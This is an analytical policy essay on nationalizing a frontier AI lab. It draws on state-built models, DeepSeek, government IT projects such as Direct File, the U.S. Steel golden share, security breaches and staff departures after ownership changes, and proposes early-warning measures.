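The data have no separate category for governments. The investment firm Bond, in its presentation of the same kind of data, includes government agencies under "academia". If public bodies' models appear only under academia and "other", they account for at most three of the 95 models, or 3%. Counting every joint project as well would raise the maximum to 8%. A state-backed institute could also appear under industry, so even 8% is an estimate.

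Stanford's chart of the 20 most productive organisations shows four models from DeepSeek and three each from Z.ai and Moonshot. The shortest bars on the chart represent one model, so TII, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory, which are not on it, each had at most one.

Stanford's list also seems to have missed Apertus, a Swiss model, since the only two European models it gives for 2025 are British and French. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), Epoch counts a model as notable if training it cost over $1 million, among other criteria. The main Apertus run took about six million chip-hours, or $12 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Stanford warns that its list is not a census, and adding Apertus would raise the public share by only about a percentage point. Either way, governments make a very small share of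 the world's leading models.

### Why the public models trailed

Compute is the easiest explanation to measure. Falcon and BLOOM each used between a seventh and a fifth of the compute of a leading private model, and Apertus used about a hundredth. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Everyone benefits from better methods, which make the same compute go about 2.8 times as far each year. A lab with a flat budget gains only that much, while the frontier gains 2.8 × 3.5, or nearly tenfold. The flat-budget lab therefore covers in a year what the frontier covers in about five and a half months:

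ln 2.8 / ln 9.9 ≈ 0.45 years

A public lab on a fixed budget falls more than six months further behind every year, however well it is run. By this simplified estimate, one that starts a year behind would be about two years behind after two more years.

A different aim also explains part of the gap. BLOOM had about the same compute as GPT-3 but used much of it for languages that the English tests did not cover. Leaving out data for legal reasons may have hurt Apertus less than one would expect. When members of the Swiss project trained small models with and without web pages whose owners object to AI collection, they found that leaving the pages out caused almost no loss of general knowledge but did cause losses in specialised fields such as medicine.

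It is hard to separate the effect of a lab's aim from that of its budget, because a lab that can't afford the frontier has a good reason to choose another goal. TII compared its model with GPT-4 when it could rent a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and by 2026 it was emphasising local dialects. The Swiss said from the start that they wanted openness and many languages, and they have acted consistently with that since.

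Most of the evidence on pay comes from researchers leaving public projects. Several of Falcon's developers left in 2023 to found Adaptive ML in Paris. Another, Guilherme Penedo, joined Hugging Face and led work on FineWeb-2, the web text dataset that the Swiss later used to train Apertus. The founders of Z.ai and Moonshot also moved from a public project to companies in which they held shares. Abu Dhabi has no reputation for paying its scientists badly, so salaries alone may not explain these moves. The founders may also have wanted control over the work.

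Public labs also have fewer customers. Blick reports that open models such as Apertus lack the everyday feedback that large companies collect from their users. Since September 2026, people who use Apertus through the Swiss company Proton have been able to share their conversations, without their names, with the researchers. A national lab could have offered its own public chatbot earlier, but it would have needed the skills of a good digital-services team.

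Bad management by the state is the explanation that matters most for the website argument, but there is least evidence about it. None of these accounts describes officials forcing bad experiments on a lab or delaying a run through purchasing rules, partly because the French and Swiss governments left the researchers alone. The Chinese and Emirati institutes answer more directly to officials, but they publish little about how decisions are made. TII's change of direction may have been a political choice, a sensible response to costs, or both.

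### DeepSeek as a rough control

Comparing labs within China controls for some of these causes. DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou that the hedge fund High-Flyer founded in 2023. It works under the same government as BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory, and American export rules have limited which chips all three can buy.

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a private company with fewer than 200 employees, released V3. It had trained the model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export controls. Training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about half as many as Apertus. V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 on the tests DeepSeek published. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1, whose full version was less than two months old. Six months after R1, the state-run Shanghai AI Laboratory built its flagship on another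 private company's model.

DeepSeek came close to the frontier despite Chinese politics and a shortage of advanced chips, so neither is enough to keep a lab far behind. Its success also weakens compute as an explanation for Apertus's results, since a good team did much more with half as much compute in the final training run. Revenue cannot explain DeepSeek's success either, since Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

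However, the comparison does not isolate state ownership, for several reasons:

- DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded. Dozens of Chinese companies trained large models in 2023 and most of them dropped out of the race, so setting the best private lab against two public ones exaggerates the difference.
- High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before the American limits took effect in 2022. The final run leaves out the experiments that these made possible.
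- DeepSeek reportedly pays as well as China's biggest technology companies and wants to build general models. The state labs differ in pay, aims and management all at once, so the comparison cannot say which of the three matters.
- The chip limits were not identical. In March 2025 the United States named BAAI on its export blacklist, which made buying American chips harder for it than for DeepSeek.

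The state and private sectors also overlap. DeepSeek recruited heavily from China's state universities, and Stanford credits one of them, Tsinghua, with a part in four notable models in 2025. Since Stanford lists only one purely academic model that year, Tsinghua must have made at least three of its four with non-academic partners, most likely companies. BAAI's largest contribution may be the people who learned to train big models there and then left. That is a return on public money, but it would disappoint a state that wanted to own the resulting models.

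A modest point against state-run labs remains. Under similar conditions, the best private lab in China clearly outperformed the public ones at general models, and ownership probably contributed, through pay, freedom or focus.

### Did good delivery records go with good labs?

The United Nations' digital-government ranking put Singapore third, the United Arab Emirates 11th, Switzerland in the twenties, France in the thirties and China 35th. The strength of their public models did not follow that order. Singapore's model was the smallest, and Singapore now adapts models built by others, while China's public labs have built the largest. The UAE best fits the idea that good services predict good labs, since it had good online services and, in 2023, the public model closest to the frontier.

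Individual IT failures are no better a guide to how a state's machine learning projects will go. In 2011 the French defence ministry introduced a payroll system called Louvois that paid thousands of soldiers too much, too little or nothing, and the government gave up on it in 2013. In 2022 the researchers who trained the language model BLOOM on a French state supercomputer had few complaints about the machine. Switzerland still had no national electronic identity when it released its language model Apertus, and voters approved one that same month by a margin of less than one percentage point.

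Six cases are too few to rule out a relationship, but the failures and the labs mostly belonged to different parts of the state. A ministry ran Louvois, while a national research organisation ran Jean Zay. Swiss federal universities hired the Apertus team and decided what to train, independently of the offices that handle identity documents. The size and aims of the projects explain more. States that wanted a translator for their own languages got one, and those that aimed at general models and paid for thousands of chips came within a year or two of the leaders at least once.

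## Which lessons carry over to a nationalized developer

Abu Dhabi, Beijing and the Swiss universities each had to build a lab from scratch. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would start with a working lab, including its researchers, code, chip contracts and customers. The question would then be whether the state would damage the lab, and how quickly. People who argue from HealthCare.gov usually ask instead whether the state could build one.

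Most of the damage would probably be lost speed. If a lab were level with its rivals at the takeover and then progressed at 80% of their pace, it would be about 2.4 months behind after a year. At half their pace it would be six months behind, which is about how far a well-run lab falls behind in a year if its budget stays flat while frontier budgets grow. So public ownership could slow a lab considerably before it did as much harm as freezing its budget would.

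### Sorting the lessons

A past failure is relevant to a nationalized lab if the lab would be exposed to the same cause. The table applies this test to seven lessons people draw from government software.

| Lesson | Cause | Would a nationalized lab have the same cause? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely to carry over** | | | |
| The state hires slowly | Vetting, veterans' preference, layers of approval | Yes, unless Congress exempts the lab | Five months into the Tech Force, agencies had hired about 200 people and only about 10 had started |
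| Officials cannot judge what contractors sell them | Too few experts on the public side | Yes, if the state buys models; less so if it employs the people who make them | HealthCare.gov, the Air Force logistics system |
| Politicians attach conditions | Officials answer to voters, unions and local interests | Yes, wherever the state holds a veto or many votes | The U.S. Steel share |
| Good work stops when leaders change | Elections, yearly budgets | Yes, most of all in an ordinary agency | Direct File, the American testing centre |
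| **Likely to mislead** | | | |
| Large launches usually fail | Untested parts go live together on a fixed date | Mostly no, because the lab's systems already run together | HealthCare.gov |
| Old databases defeat new software | Decades of records and rules that new code must match | No for research; yes if the lab has to build software for agencies | The tax agency's old code |
| The government has too few technologists | Large IT programmes need many people | Mostly no, because a few hundred people direct the research | DeepSeek matched GPT-4o with fewer than 200 employees |

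A nationalized lab would face slow hiring, poor procurement, political conditions and loss of continuity whatever it made, because these problems come from how a government employs people, spends money and changes leadership. High failure rates, old databases and the need for large numbers of staff come from the kind of product that government IT projects build, which differs from what a lab makes.

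Two of the misleading lessons could still become relevant. The first is the shortage of technologists. The federal government lost about 20,000 technology workers in a single year, according to a count cited in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?* (Moynihan, 2026). A lab could do without nearly all of them, but some could presumably judge whether a contractor's work was good. The second is old databases. A cabinet secretary with a failing benefits system would be tempted to hand it to the government's own world-class AI lab. If the lab's engineers spent their time on that system, they would take on the troubles of government IT.

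### Direct File

Direct File is useful evidence because the Treasury closed the tax service even though its software worked. The IRS accepted 140,803 returns from 12 states in the 2024 pilot and 296,531 from 25 states in 2025. Over the same period, the share of submissions that the IRS rejected fell from 27% to 12%, according to TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the agency. By May, the IRS had spent $16.2 million of the $61.2 million it had expected to spend on the service in the 2025 fiscal year. In a survey, 94% of users rated it excellent or above average, according to Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025).

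The rating makes the service look better than it was, because its managers did not survey people who registered but never submitted a return through it. These people made up 59% of the 751,000 who registered in 2025. Some found out that their state did not take part or that the service could not handle a type of income they had, and others ran into technical faults. Even so, a government team had built something new, improved it in its second year and spent less than planned.

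The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) makes the case for closing Direct File. The service handled 0.2% of the year's 146 million returns and cost at least $41 million, or $138 per return. The auditors' figure of $16.2 million covers a different period, and both figures leave out some support costs. Free File, an older scheme in which tax software companies let people on lower incomes use their products free, handled 2.7 million returns at little cost to the government.

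Supporters reply that the administration had stopped promoting Direct File. The Economic Security Project's *Direct File usage and cost levels* says that the Code for America team had expected about a million returns in 2025, and that news reports early in the season suggested the service was already dead. Smith and Zucker (2026), in *Reviving Direct File*, accuse the administration of undermining it from the first day. The auditors' account gives this some support, since Direct File's managers also blamed confusing press coverage and a lack of outreach. But a million returns at the same total cost would still have come to $41 each. Free File reached only 2.8% of eligible people after more than twenty years, so Direct File's 0.9% in its second season is weak evidence that the service had failed.

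For a lab, the dates of Direct File matter more than the argument over its cost. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS $15 million to study and design such a service. The IRS announced in May 2024 that Direct File would be permanent, and the Treasury suspended it 17 months later. Because the IRS rather than Congress had decided to make it permanent, a new administration could reverse the decision without asking Congress to repeal anything. In 2025 Congress provided another $15 million for a report on replacing it.

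A lab that officials founded by executive decision would be just as easy to close, and its early years would look worse, with enormous costs and a first model that few people preferred to ChatGPT. An existing lab that the state took over would be harder to criticize for low use, because it would already have customers. It would still need a law that set its budget for several years and limited who could shut it down.

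### The U.S. Steel share

Interference is harder to trace than closure. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the Trump administration required a golden share as a condition of its approval. The share gives the government no financial stake. It lets the government veto actions such as changing the company's name, moving its headquarters or idling its plants, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026).

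That September, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City works in Illinois, then reversed the decision within the month. The White House said it had blocked the plan by threatening to invoke the share (Transport Topics, 2025). The company's chief executive, David Burritt, later denied that the president had vetoed anything, in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He said the company had since restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel, but acknowledged that he would need approval to close a plant.

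Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's description falls between the two. In June 2026 a reporter asked him whether the golden share had influenced U.S. Steel's decisions, and he answered "A little bit". He said the company has to weigh an extra dollar of profit against the government's wish for more American steel, and that when it considers cuts, officials talk to it about growing instead. He called the policy "noses in, fingers out", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*.

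The White House and Burritt each had a reason to tell the story their own way, since the White House wanted credit for the jobs and Burritt wanted to look in charge. Adam Thierer calls the plant unprofitable in his R Street Institute essay, but the later restart suggests keeping it open may not have cost the company much. Burritt also credits the administration's tariffs with improving his business, so it is impossible to say what the plant would have earned without the government's help.

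How the influence worked is clearer than what it cost. Officials did not need a formal veto, so they left no decision for a court or congressional committee to review. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg Law article, says the agreement also complicated contract talks with the steelworkers' union at U.S. Steel and at a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs.

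A lab has fewer factory jobs to protect than a steelmaker, because a finished data centre employs few people for its cost. Pressure on a lab would more likely concern what its models do, such as which military uses they allow or how they describe the president. A phone call about a chatbot's answers would be even harder to detect than one about a steel plant. The harm would also depend on what the veto covered. The golden shares that Kim mentions would apply only where public safety was at stake, which might affect a few releases a year, while a veto over closures, like the one at U.S. Steel, affects ordinary management.

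### Running ChatGPT and guarding the models

Governments' record on IT projects applies most directly to the part of a lab that serves the public. OpenAI reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. Its staff keep the service running, handle payments, answer complaints, check users' ages and stop fraud. An agency that pays benefits does much the same work for far fewer people.

HealthCare.gov is still a poor guide to what would happen after a takeover, because its contractors' parts had never worked together under load, while ChatGPT's do so every day. A better guide is how agencies maintain services that are already running, and their record there is mixed. The tax agency has collected revenue with old software for decades, and Direct File's team cut its rejection rate by more than half in a year. But in January 2025 TIGTA warned the team that the system let people submit returns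 containing errors it could have caught. The auditors later counted 41 kinds of error, of which the team had dealt with seven by the end of the season in April. Only about 2,000 taxpayers were affected, so the team may have had more important work to do. A company that fixed a sixth of its chatbot's known faults in three months would lose customers to its rivals.

Losing customers would hurt the research too. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes how people's use of a model provides data for training the next one, and the revenue helps pay for that training. Some users would presumably leave a government-owned chatbot at once, because they tell it things they would not want an official to read.

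Governments claim to be best at guarding secrets. Sitaraman and Pascal rely on this claim when they point to the state's long experience with nuclear weapons, disease samples and classified information. The claim has some merit for physical material, since nobody is known to have stolen a complete American nuclear weapon. But in 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at a weapons plant in Oak Ridge and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium.

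The record on digital secrets is much worse. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which now runs the Tech Force, disclosed that hackers had copied the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. It soon disclosed that they had also taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people. These records included questionnaires in which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, drug use and foreign friends, as well as 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed hackers in China. The agency's inspector general had warned for years about weak security, and for most of the time the hackers had access, anyone with a stolen password could log in remotely. A House committee concluded in 2016 that basic precautions could have prevented the theft or greatly reduced it.

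Even the National Security Agency, which probably has the best digital security in the government, lost a collection of its hacking tools. An unknown group began publishing them in 2016, and in May 2017 criminals used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. This loss is more relevant to a well-protected lab than the personnel agency's failure, which, by the reasoning that applies to websites, should count little against such a lab under a different department.

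These cases resemble the theft of a model more closely than an attempt to steal uranium would. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a laptop's drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place. The state's success in guarding bombs and viruses is therefore only weak evidence that it could guard model files. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that labs may be unable to keep their models from a determined foreign state without the government's help. This is a good reason for intelligence agencies to advise private labs and vet their staff, which does not require the state to own the labs.

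### When a lab changes hands

No government has taken over a frontier lab, so the evidence on how a change of owner affects researchers comes from other organisations. That evidence concerns two risks, that researchers leave and that those who stay do less.

The management scholar J. Daniel Kim used US census records to track workers whose technology start-ups were bought by larger companies. A third of these workers left within a year, compared with 12% of the people the same buyers had hired directly. The acquired workers had chosen to work for a start-up but ended up at a big company. Researchers at a nationalized lab would be in a similar position, and rival labs would be competing to hire them.

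Amit Seru, a finance professor, compared companies that conglomerates had bought with companies whose similar deals had fallen through for unrelated reasons. The acquired companies went on to produce fewer and less original patents, mostly because the inventors who stayed became less productive, not because others left. A government that counted only resignations would therefore miss much of the damage. Both studies concern private buyers, though, and patents are a rough measure of research.

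OpenAI's staff reacted quickly to a change of control in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, and by Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. Part of their motive was financial, since a planned share sale would have made many of them rich. The threat was credible because a competitor could hire the whole staff at once. Staff would have fewer places to go if the government took over every leading American lab at the same time.

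The US government has changed the operators of some national laboratories while continuing to own them. The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943 and Livermore since 1952. In 2006 and 2007 the Energy Department handed both to consortia that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel. Livermore lost well over a thousand jobs in the following year, because the new contract cost more while the laboratory's budget fell. Many scientists blamed their for-profit managers for the extra bureaucracy, but a National Academies committee concluded in 2012 that most of it came from government oversight. Both laboratories kept working on nuclear weapons, and no employer could have outbid the government for people with that expertise.

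The most encouraging case is Rolls-Royce, which went bankrupt in February 1971 because its new jet engine, the RB211, had cost far more than planned. The British government nationalized the aero-engine business, a group of veteran engineers led by Stanley Hooker came out of retirement to fix the design, and airlines were flying with the engine the following year. Rolls-Royce returned to private ownership in 1987, and its current large engines descend from the RB211. This is only one case, and its circumstances are close to those in Schneier and Sanders's plan, where investors have already given up on the labs. Few competitors were bidding for Rolls-Royce's staff, and the government was rescuing the company. A government that took over a thriving lab against its will would have neither advantage.

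For that situation there is only a thought experiment, in which jhallard imagines a government forcing a lab to remove its model's refusals to help with certain military work. The employees comply, but more slowly, working fewer late nights and writing more memos to protect themselves. Then three or four senior people leave within a month, probably safety researchers whose beliefs the order offended and who can afford to give up their shares. Managers spend their time reorganising teams. Investors begin to price in political risk, the lab struggles to pay for the computing it has ordered, and the government rescues it in return for board seats. By then the lab has fallen behind the frontier.

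Events in 2026 tested the beginning of this scenario. In February the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry, and declared the company a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic kept adding about 200 employees a month, and in the third quarter it could not get enough computing power to meet demand. The threats and blacklisting did not set off the decline, but the government went no further, so the later stages remain untested.

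How employees react would also depend on what the government wanted. At the end of November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. People with those views might welcome a government that slowed the work down, but they would probably be the first to leave if it took over to speed up military development.

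### How exposed each form would be

**A new public lab** would be subject to every lesson in the upper half of the table. It would have to hire everyone through the slow channel, buy all its computing power and survive at least one change of government before its first good model. Its one advantage is that Congress could write sensible rules at the start. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might even use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the available computing power that private labs could not train frontier models. That would solve the new lab's chip shortage, but lawyers disagree about whether the act allows it.

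A takeover postpones the hiring problem because the staff are already there. The urgent risks are staff departures and slower work, followed by political conditions. Slow hiring starts to matter as people leave. If a lab lost a fifth of its researchers in a year and took ten months to fill each post, about a sixth of its research jobs would be empty at any time.

A contractor-operated laboratory can pay and hire outside civil-service rules, so the hiring lesson mostly doesn't carry over. The quality of the government's supervision still matters. At the Energy Department, supervision drifted from setting goals into managing the work. The state also has to know enough to choose a good operator and to recognise a bad one.

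**A defence contract or joint venture** leaves research to the company and depends most on the buyer's expertise. To show how hard the buying would be, jhallard gives the example of a government asking for a model just as clever as the current one but without its refusals. Nobody could specify this in technical terms, because researchers do not fully understand how a model's abilities and refusals are connected. The Air Force failed to specify a logistics system, whose job was far easier to describe. A model bought once would also stop being the best on the market within about three months, so the contract would have to cover a continuing supply.

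An equity stake exposes a lab to political conditions and little else, and how exposed it is depends on the votes and vetoes attached. The government's stake in Intel is a block of ordinary shares, while its share in U.S. Steel gives it a veto but no financial stake.

Some analysts use "soft" nationalization more broadly than Thierer does, to mean a gradual build-up of government powers over labs that remain privately owned. Officials might begin with reporting duties and inspectors who work inside the lab, as federal inspectors do at nuclear power stations. They could then require a licence for large training runs, and finally choose board members, as the government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. These analysts expect Washington to get most of what it wants this way and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

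The hiring and purchasing lessons barely apply to a nationalized developer, because the company would still do its own hiring and buying. The lessons about political conditions apply in full, and so does the need for experts, since an inspector who cannot follow the research is no use. Some government powers would slow a lab whoever owned it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training runs or releases. Anthropic had recently delayed the start of its next model by six weeks, so a fair test would compare a nationalized lab with private labs under the same safety rules, rather than with the unregulated race of 2025.

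The balance between these forms may change as labs automate their work. jhallard argues that a lab which depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure because they can quit. A lab that depends on 15 executives and a large number of AI agents looks more like a defence contractor, which the government knows how to deal with. If he is right, a takeover would become less damaging the longer the state waited. But he is unsure how far automation will go, and thinks the judgement of the last 50 people might never be replaceable. Key people who left would also become harder to replace as the group shrank.

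### Signs in the first year

A nationalized lab might take a year or more to release a model that showed whether the takeover had done harm. Four measures would change sooner, and outsiders could track them if the government published the figures. Each needs a baseline, so the lab would have to record its own figures for the year before any takeover announcement.

The useful measure of hiring speed is the number of days between a candidate accepting an offer and starting work with full access to the lab's systems. The Tech Force's backlog showed why counting offers is not enough. If the median rose from a few weeks to several months, the lab would already be losing candidates to its rivals.

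*Days to get compute* covers two delays. The first is the time a researcher waits between asking for chips and starting an experiment. Before the takeover, this was probably hours or days. The second is the time between deciding to buy more capacity and signing a contract. If a lab took as long to place an order as the national laboratories took to get money moved between budget categories, it would be planning with figures from the previous generation of models.

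A small experiment at a nationalized lab should need approval from at most one office, which an observer could check. The lab should also have a short list of people who can halt a full training run, and should practise halting one. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that both technical staff and leaders have this power, and that a board of experts with legal authority from Congress approve each new training run. She would have teams report to the leadership every quarter, whenever a model shows a dangerous ability from an agreed list, and each time they scale up effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) by a set factor.

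This need not take much of anyone's time. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and a report is due at every increase of k, the number of reports in a year is:

ln g / ln k

In 2025 the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set k at 2, 4 and 6. With g at about 10, roughly the recent pace of the frontier, OpenAI's rule would require about three reports a year and the others fewer than two each. Governments can also move urgent news quickly when they design a system for it. After American intelligence agencies set up a special channel for critical warnings, the time to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one within the first year, according to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. A lab would have cause for concern if it had to file far more reports than these rules imply, or if its staff had to wait for a reply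 before continuing their work.

Total staff turnover would be a poor measure of the damage done by a takeover, because a lab can lose hundreds of salespeople without harm. Before the takeover, the research leaders could draw up a confidential list of the people whose loss would set the work back most. Suppose the list has 300 names and 10% of them leave in a normal year. About seven or eight would then leave in an average quarter, and 15 or more would leave by chance only about once in a hundred quarters. Losing that many in the first three months after the takeover would be a clear warning. The list would have to stay secret, or competitors could use it to recruit.

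Seru found that the people who stay also slow down, so the lab needs another check. It could track how long it takes to get from a proposal to a result the team trusts, and ask outside experts every six months how far its unreleased models are behind the best public ones.

A government that plans to track these signs would do better without its habit of monitoring individual workers. Sam Corcos, whom Moynihan holds responsible for ending Direct File, now leads a federal technology office. By November 2026 he had told its 200 workers to send a daily summary of their work and threatened action against anyone who did not. A minister would learn almost nothing about a research lab from such summaries, and the researchers with the most job offers would be the first to object.
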